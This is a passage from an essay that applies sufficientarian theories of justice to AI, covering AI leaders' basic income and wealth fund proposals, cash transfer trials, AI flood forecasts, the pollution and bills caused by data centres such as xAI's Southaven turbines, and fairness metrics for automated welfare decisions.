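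Finally, they argue that the world economy must meet standards of justice because people can't escape its rules. Some philosophers would apply the same principles between countries as within them, while others require only a minimum for everyone. On the weaker view, this argument also stops applying once everyone has that minimum. A sufficientarian could therefore accept most of what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say, and would have to reject only the argument from birth and the more demanding version of the argument from the world economy.

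### How technology raises the minimum

The guaranteed minimum can change over time. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on what technology makes possible. In 1900 nobody had a claim to antibiotics, because they didn't exist. Today, a child who dies of pneumonia for lack of cheap antibiotics has less than the minimum on any reasonable account. If AI makes better health care and education easy to provide, people's basic entitlements may grow to include them. Unlike a threshold tied to middle incomes, this minimum rises only when society becomes able to give everyone something important.

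A rising minimum also changes the health budget case, in which the last of 1,000 patients costs $1 million to treat. AI might cut that cost to $1,000. But it might also find treatments for people who couldn't be treated before at any price. There would then be more patients to treat, so we can't assume that progress will make the minimum cheaper to secure.

### What the leaders of AI companies propose

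Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI may bring very fast growth and very high inequality. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects a significant fraction of the workforce to need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He mentions a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone), funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, through which people would own investments.

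Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an overview of the company's proposals, links each measure to the level of unemployment in the United States. At about 5 per cent, Anthropic would open existing investment accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add help with basic needs. It considers a basic income, along with public wealth funds and other ways to share ownership, only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. A sufficientarian would prefer a different trigger, because someone can keep her job and still fall below the minimum if her pay drops. Anthropic accepts that governments should watch wages and job quality as well.

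OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund for every citizen, among other ideas the company describes as early and exploratory. The fund would include people with no investments of their own, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, and would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. Peter Knight (2026) writes in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and now favours such funds or "universal basic compute". Under the second idea, which Altman described on a podcast in 2024, everyone would get a share of an AI system's computing power to use, sell or give away.

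Elon Musk promises more than a minimum. He told an audience at the White House that AI and robots would most likely bring "universal high income" and better health care for all, according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026; SI stands for superintelligence). In June he proposed that the US Treasury send people money directly, arguing that AI would raise output enough to prevent inflation (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*).

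| Proposal | Does it guarantee a minimum? | Does it share ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes (Amodei) | Yes, if the payment alone is enough to live on | No |
| Capital accounts (Amodei, Anthropic) | No, because their value can fall | Yes, individually |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | No, unless the state tops up the returns | Yes, collectively |
| Basic compute (Altman) | Only a minimum of computing power | Only if people get a share of the total and not a fixed amount |
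| Universal high income (Musk) | Yes in aim, but without a stated level | No |

The funds would at first pay too little to live on, though their stakes could become far more valuable. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, worth $42.6 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Divided among 340 million Americans, that is about $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get $5 a year. Altman wants every leading American AI company to contribute the same percentage. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the major companies, which would be worth $7 trillion according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). At the same payout rate, each American would get about $820 a year, or each person about $34 if the money were shared among everyone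 in the world, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument suggests.

### A payment can meet the minimum and leave the gap

Suppose one person has an income of 10 and another has 100, and each receives 20 from outside, so they now have 30 and 120. If the minimum is 25, both have enough. The richer person's income has fallen from ten times the poorer person's to four times, but the gap between them is still 90. A sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis sees no need for further redistribution. An egalitarian who cares about ratios would say that inequality has fallen a lot, while one who cares about absolute gaps would say that it hasn't changed.

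Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make a similar point with the variance of incomes, a measure based on how far each income is from the average. They say that an equal payment to everyone leaves the variance unchanged. This is true of incomes in dollars, but not of the measure they define, which first divides each income by the average. In the example, that measure falls from 0.67 to 0.36 because the payment raises the average from 55 to 75.

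They are right that the effect on inequality depends heavily on who pays. If the government raises the 40 units by taking 20 from each person, their incomes return to 10 and 100. Taxing both incomes at the same rate, about 36 per cent, leaves them with roughly 26 and 84. Taxing only the richer person leaves them with 30 and 80. The last two plans both secure the minimum, so "enough and nothing more" gives no reason to choose between them.

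### Payments, guarantees and shares

Growiec and colleagues focus mainly on "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people can. They expect wages in such an economy to shrink towards zero as a share of income, and almost all income to go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, mainly computing hardware and robots. They therefore conclude that lasting reductions in inequality require either taxing this capital income and paying out the revenue to everyone, or giving everyone a share of the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital.

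To compare these policies, suppose the poorer person is a worker with a wage of 10 and the richer one owns capital that earns 100. In a boom, AI replaces the worker and capital earns 1,000. In a slump, the worker keeps the job and capital earns 60. The owner's capital funds every policy. The table shows the worker's income.

| Policy | Now | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 to each person | 30 | 20 | 30 |
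| Top up anyone below 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Give each an equal share of a fund that owns 20 per cent of capital | 20 | 100 | 16 |

The flat payment is enough now only because the worker also has a wage. The fund does best in the boom but leaves the worker short now and in the slump. A government could combine the guarantee with the fund, giving the worker 25 now, 100 in the boom and 25 in the slump. This is a version of "enough first, then equality", and it seems better than either policy alone.

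A fixed payment also becomes less important as the economy grows. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying it to total capital income, but they expect owners to lobby for it to grow more slowly. A share of capital needs no such rule, but it would require a ban on selling the shares, since otherwise people in need of cash would sell them and ownership would become concentrated again. Both policies need cooperation between countries, because owners can move capital abroad.

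Growiec and colleagues see little value in a "token tax", a tax on the use of AI models, because they expect the income from AI software to become a tiny share of the economy. This is a good objection if the aim is equality, but a weaker one if the aim is a fixed minimum. Suppose AI software earns 10 per cent of national income today and 1 per cent after the economy has grown a hundredfold. It would then earn ten times as much, and the tax could pay for a larger minimum than it can now.

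Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show how much the aim matters. In their model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace, such as translators, and raises the wages of those who build it, such as machine learning engineers. A government taxes the engineers to support the displaced workers. If it only wants to keep the displaced workers at their old level of consumption, the tax rate rises at first and later falls. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate keeps rising. These invented wages follow the same pattern:

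| Stage | Displaced worker's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax that keeps the worker at 10 | Tax that gives both the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Early | 8 | 14 | 14% | 21% |
| Middle | 5 | 25 | 20% | 40% |
| Late | 4 | 100 | 6% | 48% |

The objection that a minimum demands too much is therefore weaker in a very rich economy, provided the minimum doesn't rise as fast as income. Funding a minimum is harder in the early and middle stages of the transition to AI. Jackson and Kanik find that if a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers it displaces, so a tax on AI companies alone wouldn't be enough. Their lower target, restoring displaced workers' previous incomes, also isn't quite a sufficientarian minimum, because it would return a cleaner who was poor before AI to poverty and a well-paid programmer to comfort.

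### What money can't buy when everyone has it

Musk's claim about inflation is plausible for things that robots can make in any quantity, but less so for land. If a town has 100 equally good homes and everyone's income doubles, there are still 100 homes, and their price will probably go up.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that automation makes ever cheaper and another in fixed supply. Automation raises the price of the scarce good only if people spend less in total on the cheap one, which leaves them more to spend on the scarce one. Each person's share of the scarce good is then a weighted average of their share of the remaining purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset itself. If the scarce good is land and the weights are equal, someone with average purchasing power who owns no land gets to use half the average amount. Everyone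 can therefore have plenty of manufactured goods while a few people have most of the good locations.

A minimum income may fail to secure a home. In Song's model, recipients are at least as well off with cash as with goods of the same value, but providing a good directly is the cheapest way to ensure everyone gets a given amount of it. This supports guaranteeing housing separately from income, as ministries already do with water.

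Song's results also make basic compute look like a risky basis for a minimum, because a share of compute might be worth a great deal or almost nothing. The income from owning chips can fall almost to zero if better software lets a fixed stock of chips do more and more, and demand stops growing. That income persists if chips still limit how much people can use AI.

### What large trials of cash payments found

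Researchers have tested cash payments on thousands of people, but never in an economy where AI does most of the work. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment led people to work about 1.3 fewer hours a week and earn about $1,500 less a year. Counting the payments, they were still about $9,900 a year better off than the group given $50. They had less stress and more secure access to food in the first year, but these gains faded, and the researchers found no improvement in physical health.

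The results are more striking where people are poorer. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 households in rural Kenya. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. A follow-up study in 2025 estimated that infant deaths had fallen by nearly half. In another Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly promised adults about 75 cents a day for twelve years. After two years, the recipients were working no less overall, although many had left paid jobs to start small businesses.

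These are good reasons to expect that cash will bring very poor people closer to having enough. They are weaker evidence about a national basic income, because donors paid for the trials and nobody had to raise taxes. The low inflation in Kenya also doesn't settle Musk's argument, since local shops and workers there had spare capacity. In a brief survey, Growiec and colleagues find that trials generally show little harm to employment and some improvement in well-being, but they note that no country has yet introduced a permanent basic income. A small reduction in work matters if taxes on wages pay for the minimum, but it would matter much less if machines were doing the work anyway.

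Another difficulty is that an income that is enough for one person may not be enough if others depend on it too. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes a woman in Santa Cruz, California, who received about $1,300 a month for a year. Soon after the payments began, her grandfather died, and her mother and sister moved in with her and her small son. Shared equally among the four of them, the money would have been about $325 each a month. Paying every individual would avoid part of this problem.

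### Having enough and still depending on the owners

Suppose a few companies own nearly all the AI and robots, hardly anyone else's labour is worth paying for, and the companies give everybody a comfortable income that they can cut whenever they like. Nobody would be below the income threshold, but people would think carefully before criticising the companies, and they couldn't go on strike. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call these people dominated, because someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention non-domination as a further reason to give everyone access to advanced technology.

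Sufficientarians can reply that independence is part of having enough. Axelsen and Nielsen's standard already includes political freedom and respectful social relations, so on their account the people in this example fall short. This is a good reply, but it changes what a government has to provide. An income paid at a company's discretion no longer counts as enough, however generous, though it comes closer to the minimum if people have a legal right to it that they can defend in court and at elections.

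Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. Altman's plan for the government stake follows the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor used a veto to cut that year's payment by about half, to $1,022 per person, and the state's highest court later upheld the veto. Alaskans collectively owned the fund but had no enforceable right to a particular dividend.

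A citizen with one 340-millionth of an AI fund would also have no real say in what the companies do. The government would hold that power, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a financial stake in its own decision on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Basic compute could make people more dependent on the company that supplies it if they can't use it anywhere else, whereas they could at least take cash to a competitor.

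Like a threshold for political influence, a threshold for independence depends partly on what others have. A sufficientarian who includes independence in the minimum may therefore have to accept either Hickey's upper limit or strict rules on what money can buy in politics. She would still disagree with egalitarians about wealth that gives its owners no power over anyone, such as a larger house or better wine.

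### AI forecasts for people in danger

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that in most situations people don't yet need AI to secure their basic rights, but they mention predicting extreme weather as a possible exception. Forecasts are cheap to share, so they are among the easiest benefits of AI to give to everyone.

Flood forecasters usually adjust their models with years of measurements from a gauge in the river, but many rivers in poor countries have no gauge. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained an AI model on records from 5,680 gauges around the world and tested it on rivers whose records they had left out of the training. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that its predictions of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the leading global system, run by the European Union, or better. The model brought forecasts in parts of Africa and Asia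 close to the quality already available in Europe.

Reliability was measured by combining precision, the share of warnings that are followed by a flood, with recall, the share of floods that follow a warning. Suppose a river floods ten times. One system gives 12 warnings and catches six of the floods, so its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. Another gives 30 warnings and catches nine, so its precision is 30 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent. The first system has the higher combined score, usually calculated as the harmonic mean, by 0.55 to 0.45. But it misses four floods, while the second misses one. If a missed flood leaves a family far below the minimum and a false alarm makes them lose a morning's work, the family may well prefer the second system, at least until they start ignoring it because of the false alarms.

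AI has also improved general weather forecasts. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the main European forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. Its advantage may not extend to the most dangerous weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading AI models they tested predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind less accurately than a conventional model, and tended to underestimate how extreme it would be. AI models learn from past weather, and a record is by definition more extreme than any earlier weather in that place.

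Google publishes its flood forecasts for free. They covered more than 80 countries when the *Nature* paper appeared, and in 2025 the company said they covered about two billion people. But according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, roughly two billion people worldwide have no internet access, so many of those at risk need someone to pass the forecast on. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based predictions of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. An earlier trial of a conventional forecast in 250 Indian villages gives some reason to think this helps. Farmers planted less land when they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and spent more on their crops when the news was good.

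A warning helps people most if they have the money to act on it. In July 2020, when forecasts predicted severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the UN's World Food Programme sent about $53 by phone to each of more than 23,000 households before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared them with similar households that the agency had not managed to pay. The households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The forecasts came from conventional models. AI could let agencies do the same on rivers without gauges, as long as people there have phone accounts and someone has set the money aside.

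## What limits would a minimum set on data centres and automated decisions?

AI flood forecasts come from data centres, and people living nearby may breathe their exhaust or share their water supply. Data centres used about 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5 and 15.3 per cent by 2030, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers burn gas on site to generate electricity instead.

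### The gas turbines beside Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. Court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) show that xAI started with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, put the number at 69 by August. Only 14 of those had selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Nitrogen oxides damage the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

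The company doesn't publish hourly emissions, and the nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away, so two research teams used satellites. Qiang and colleagues compared nitrogen dioxide above land within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the amount above similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away. Between April and July 2026, the difference exceeded that on the same days in the two previous years by about half the usual amount near the site. No other US urban location among the 656 they checked had shown an increase this unusual since 2020. The extra pollution shifted with the wind and grew as turbines arrived. About 116,000 people live where the increase was clearest. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent are below the poverty line.

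The teams disagree about how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues multiplied each turbine's running time by an emission rate for its model and got 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld and colleagues worked backwards from the satellite plume and the wind speed and got 870, about four times as much. That figure includes a 78 per cent increase, which they added because the same method underestimated emissions from seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. Without the increase, their estimate was 489, still more than twice the other team's. Records of gas deliveries support the lower estimate, assuming the turbines burn as cleanly as ones that engineers tested elsewhere. Monitors in the exhaust stacks would settle the dispute, but Mississippi doesn't require them on the temporary turbines. Both estimates are far above the 47 kilograms an hour that Gauld and colleagues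 calculate from the permit for a permanent plant on the site.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that emissions of 216 kilograms an hour cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, through particles that form downwind. If emissions are four times as high and deaths rise in proportion, the toll is about 18. Neither estimate includes deaths from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly. Half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres from the turbines, and 82 per cent occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed them to operate.

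### The lawsuit

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines didn't need air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens take polluters to court. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

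The US government has tried to stop the case. It asked an appeal court to pause the suit, and xAI, which makes the AI model Grok, supported the request with a brief stating that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it couldn't end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

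On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. She held that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the regulator's opinion does not bind the court. The suit can now go ahead, but Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law.

The turbines are still running under an order that Mississippi agreed with the company. The order bars new units after 15 July 2026 and sets a removal date for each existing one, but it doesn't cap their total emissions. The turbines with catalysts, which are the cleanest, must be removed by the end of 2026, while most of the others may stay until some time between March and July 2027.

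### Water and electricity bills

Data centres also use water, mostly to carry away heat by evaporation. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, or half a litre a day for each American. But the water comes from particular rivers and wells. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's supply in 2021. Residents shared the rest with other businesses, but it still came to more than 500 litres a day for each resident, so nobody was near the 50 litres a day in UN guidance. The same data centres could be a serious danger in a town with a shrinking aquifer. To apply a minimum, officials need to know how much water a town will have in its driest year, which they can't work out from the national total or the data centre's share.

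The evidence on whether data centres raise household electricity bills seems contradictory. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that every 10 per cent increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 per cent. The explanation is that a big new customer helps to pay the grid's large fixed costs. But low prices may also attract data centres. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the length of the highways planned for each state in 1947, which weakly predicts where data centres went. They argue that it has no other connection with electricity prices once population and income are taken into account. Their statistical test allows for the weak prediction, but it can't rule out some other link between highways and prices.

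*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks at future prices instead, modelling 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a family that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Both studies can be right, since the first covers years up to 2024 and warns that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

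The average increase also doesn't show which households can afford it. A family with $10 left each month after paying for essentials would fall $6.40 short, while a richer family might not notice. Compensation could protect the first family without stopping the data centres. Paying two million poor households $16.40 a month for the six months would cost about $197 million, compared with $4.54 billion a year for new power plants and lines in the model.

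Zhou and colleagues find that building gas plants beside the data centres would reduce the increase in electricity prices to 0.92 cents. But the plants would cause more pollution near homes, as at Southaven, unless they had catalysts.

### How a threshold rule would judge a project

A threshold rule forbids a project if it would push anyone below the minimum or make anyone already below it worse off. Cost-benefit analysis instead adds up everyone's gains and losses. Under rules on unequal exposure, the test is whether one group bears more of the burden than others.

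Suppose a county must build a power station for a data centre, and the minimum is 10 units of well-being. The hundred residents of Riverside each have 10.5 units, and the hundred residents of Hillside each have 20. Building the whole station in Riverside would lower each Riverside resident's well-being by 1 unit. Building it all in Hillside, where the homes are closer to the site, would lower each Hillside resident's well-being by 3. The county can also split the station between the two places.

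| Share built in Riverside | Level in Riverside | Level in Hillside | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5 | 20 | 100 |
| Three-quarters | 9.75 | 19.25 | 150 |
| Half | 10 | 18.5 | 200 |
| None | 10.5 | 17 | 300 |

Under cost-benefit analysis, the county would build everything in Riverside. Under a rule of equal burdens, it would build three-quarters there, because everyone then loses 0.75 units, but this still leaves Riverside below the minimum. The threshold rule allows the county to build at most half there, and it will build exactly half if it also minimises the total loss.

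If Riverside started at 14, the threshold rule would let the county put four power stations there, one after another, even if it were the county's only Black neighbourhood. People who find that unjust have to either add another principle to sufficiency or argue that a community treated as a dumping ground lacks the respectful social relations that are part of having enough.

Whether the rule allows the Southaven turbines depends on how we define the minimum. If it is the WHO guideline for fine particles, nearly everyone already breathes air that exceeds it, so the rule forbids any project that adds particles anywhere, including drawing the same power from the grid. Qiang and colleagues' main model implies that the turbines do about as much harm per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns some coal, once sulphur and directly emitted particles are also counted. If the minimum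 is a limit on individual risk, like the Dutch flood standard, the turbines probably pass. More than a million people live within 150 kilometres, so about two deaths a year among them is an average annual risk of at most two in a million, and the Dutch limit is five times that.

The first version is too strict, and the second overlooks small risks to many people. A better rule would let developers offset the harm they do, for example by paying to replace old diesel buses in the same neighbourhoods. The Clean Air Act already has a similar rule for areas that fail a national air standard, where anyone building a large new source of pollution must secure cuts at least as large from other sources.

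Cost-benefit analysis has its own problems here, because the result depends on how long a turbine stays at a site and whom the analyst counts. Fitting catalysts to the turbines that lack them would prevent about 88 per cent of the deaths, but over the turbines' remaining time at Southaven, the harm avoided would be worth less than 8 per cent of the cost. For a new turbine used for 30 years, the benefits are about one and a half times the cost if the analyst counts people in every state, but less than a third of the cost if only Mississippians count. A threshold rule gives a person in Tennessee the same protection as one in Mississippi, and it is just as strict when a turbine will move elsewhere next year.

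But a rule that required the catalysts at any price would face Widerquist's problem of the thousandth patient. At the value Qiang and colleagues place on a life, the 8 per cent figure implies spending roughly $140 million or more for each death avoided during the turbines' remaining time on site. It would make more sense to require catalysts on new turbines and meanwhile run the cleanest existing ones first. Running the cleanest first needs no new equipment and would reduce deaths by 20 to 34 per cent.

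### When small projects add up

The 4.4 deaths a year average less than a tenth of a death for each of the 57 turbines, so an official who reviews one turbine at a time may reasonably think that each makes almost no difference.

Suppose a town's air contains 9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, the limit is 10, and each of twenty projects would add 0.1. If the regulator ignores any addition smaller than 0.2, all twenty will pass and the level will rise to 11. If the regulator keeps a running total of the additions, the first ten projects will get permits and the eleventh will not, although it would do as much damage as the first.

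The minimum determines how much pollution the town can accept, but not who may emit it. Officials could auction the remaining microgram, share it equally among applicants, or reserve it for a hospital's boiler. A sufficientarian has reason to insist on the limit on total pollution, and to favour the hospital if people would fall below the minimum without it. If nobody needs either of two data centres to reach the minimum, sufficientarianism gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

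### What permits and laws limit

Qiang and colleagues' survey of permits shows that a turbine's emission limit depends heavily on whether officials call it temporary. The limits below are for nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, in parts per million (ppm).

| Rule or permit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mississippi's letter to xAI, July 2025 | No permit for turbines that stay less than 12 months |
| Permit for Colossus 1, xAI's earlier Memphis site, 2025 | Catalysts on 15 turbines and a limit of 2 ppm |
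| Federal standard for new temporary turbines, January 2026 | Up to 25 ppm for a stay of up to 24 months |
| Permit for the permanent Southaven plant, March 2026 | Catalysts, continuous monitoring and a limit of 2 ppm |
| Mississippi's agreed order, July 2026 | Leaving dates, but no catalysts and no total cap |
| California licence for two formerly temporary turbines, 2026 | Catalysts and a limit of 2.5 ppm in normal operation |

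The same model of turbine could therefore face a strict limit on one side of the state line and none on the other. Exhaust limits also don't guarantee clean air, because enough turbines can pollute a neighbourhood even if each one meets the limit. To get a permit for a large permanent plant, the applicant must show that the plant won't make local air pollution exceed a national standard. This requirement is close to a threshold rule, but classing the Southaven turbines as temporary exempted them from it. The state also left the temporary turbines out when it reviewed the permanent plant.

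Qiang and colleagues recommend emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it is used. A proposed federal rule on mobile turbines, which reached the White House for review in October 2026, could set such standards. The rule would cover turbines that move every year, but a town with many turbines would still need a cap on their total emissions.

Electricity rules are mostly meant to stop data centres from passing the cost of new equipment on to other customers. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new data centres served by AEP Ohio, the state's main utility for them, to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers. But in Zhou and colleagues' main case, 68 per cent of the increase in household costs comes from higher wholesale prices, which a data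 centre can cause even if it pays for all the equipment it needs. A law that protected a minimum would limit what poor households pay for essential electricity, whatever made the price go up.

### Who reaches the threshold when a computer decides?

An automated decision can also leave someone without enough. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems now help decide who receives welfare, public housing, loans and parole.

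Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, separate predicting something about a person, such as whether she will still be unemployed in six months, from deciding what to do about it. Automated decision systems often combine the two. A wealthy engineer and a penniless cleaner may have the same chance of finding work, but a sufficientarian agency would give the training place to the cleaner, because only she is below the minimum.

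Even a perfect prediction can therefore be used to apply the wrong rule. Austria's employment service designed a system to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and the service planned to concentrate expensive help on the middle group. That may get the most people into jobs for the money spent, but like the headcount rule, it helps Tom instead of Mara.

Once an agency has chosen sufficiency as its aim, it needs a way to check the results. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose two measures. If U is how well off a decision leaves someone and t is the threshold, the first is the share of all people for whom U is greater than t. The second compares that share between groups, and is satisfied when

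P(U > t | group a) = P(U > t | group b).

Both measures are necessary. The share of people who have enough could be 95 per cent while the other 5 per cent all belong to one minority, a bias that only a comparison between groups would show. That comparison is not sufficient by itself, because it would show perfect equality if only 1 per cent of each group had enough.

Hertweck and colleagues warn against checking only whether each group's average is above the threshold. The figures below, for two groups of 100 people and a threshold of 10, show why.

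| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 95 people at 10.1, five at 2 | 95 people at 9.5, five at 30 |
| Average level | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Share with enough | 95% | 5% |
| Average shortfall | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average squared shortfall | 3.20 | 0.24 |

Judged by the average, group 2 has enough and group 1 doesn't, although 95 per cent of group 2 fall short. Comparing the share of people who have enough corrects this mistake but, like the headcount rule, ignores how far the others fall short. This doesn't matter in Hertweck and colleagues' example of a pill that cures only if the patient takes all of it. For food or housing support, an agency should also report the size of the shortfalls, which can reverse the comparison, as the last row shows.

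### Equal error rates and minimum accuracy

Many fairness tests require a system to make mistakes equally often for different groups. Suppose a government uses software to decide claims for a disability benefit. In group A, the software approves 900 of the 1,000 people entitled to the benefit (90 per cent). In group B, it approves 140 of the 200 people entitled (70 per cent), because their medical records are less complete.

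The easiest way to equalise the rates is to refuse another 200 entitled people in group A, but this levelling down helps nobody in group B. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell proposed instead setting a minimum rate for every group, which they call "levelling up". If the minimum is 80 per cent, the government has to find 20 more entitled people in group B, perhaps by having doctors check the incomplete files.

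| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Entitled people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 900 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 160 |
| Equal rates by refusing more of A | 700 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 360 |
| Minimum of 80% for each group | 900 (90%) | 160 (80%) | 140 |
| Equal rates by approving more of B | 900 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 120 |

The last row is better still, so the example counts against demanding equal rates without saying how to reach them, not against equality itself. The minimum prevents levelling down only below 80 per cent. The government could still refuse 100 more people in group A and meet the minimum, so it also needs a rule against making anyone worse off merely to equalise the figures.

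Software that approves every claim would meet this kind of minimum by reaching everyone who is entitled, but it would also pay people who aren't and might exhaust the budget. The government therefore has to monitor both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. Wrong refusals, which may leave someone without food, are more serious than wrong approvals, which usually cost only money.

A minimum for groups also does not protect every person in them. With 80 per cent accuracy, 40 entitled people in group B still get nothing. Sufficientarians care about individuals, so they should also want a quick appeal to a human official, and perhaps payments that continue until the appeal is over.

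The effects of automated decisions can add up, as those of turbines do. Suppose ten landlords each reject 30 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, fewer than one applicant in 100,000 will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same software and get the same answers, all ten will reject the same 30 per cent. Each landlord's system could pass its own audit while almost a third of applicants had nowhere to live. An auditor who wants to protect the minimum has to count the people without homes as well as each landlord's errors.

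### Unequal treatment above the minimum

Suppose a law firm's software shortlists 40 per cent of qualified men and 20 per cent of equally qualified women, and all the applicants already have good jobs. Nobody falls below the minimum, so a sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis can't object to the distribution, even though the treatment seems clearly unfair.

Gabriel defends a more egalitarian standard. Rawls's principles apply to a society's main institutions because these shape people's prospects from birth and determine how inequalities build up. Gabriel argues that AI systems are now part of those institutions, so they must meet the same principles. Citizens must be able to understand and accept the reasons for using a system, and the system must respect their basic liberties. People of similar ability should also have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class, and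 the law firm's software violates this requirement.

Gabriel also applies the difference principle, which requires a system to do as much for the worst off as any alternative design could, not just improve their position. Suppose the minimum is 10. One design leaves the worst-off group at 12 and everyone else at 30, and another leaves the worst-off group at 14 and everyone else at 20. Gabriel's standard requires the second design. A sufficientarian who wants "enough and nothing more" has no preference, and one who maximises total well-being above the minimum will usually choose the first.

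One objection is that Rawls meant the difference principle for institutions taken together. A government could adopt the first design and use taxes to raise the worst-off group to 16, which is better for them than the second design alone. Gabriel replies that later payments can't repair every inequality, particularly when it damages people's self-respect. His reply is convincing for the women the law firm overlooked, since a cheque wouldn't give them the careers they were qualified for, but less convincing for software that sets insurance prices, where money can make up for most of the loss.

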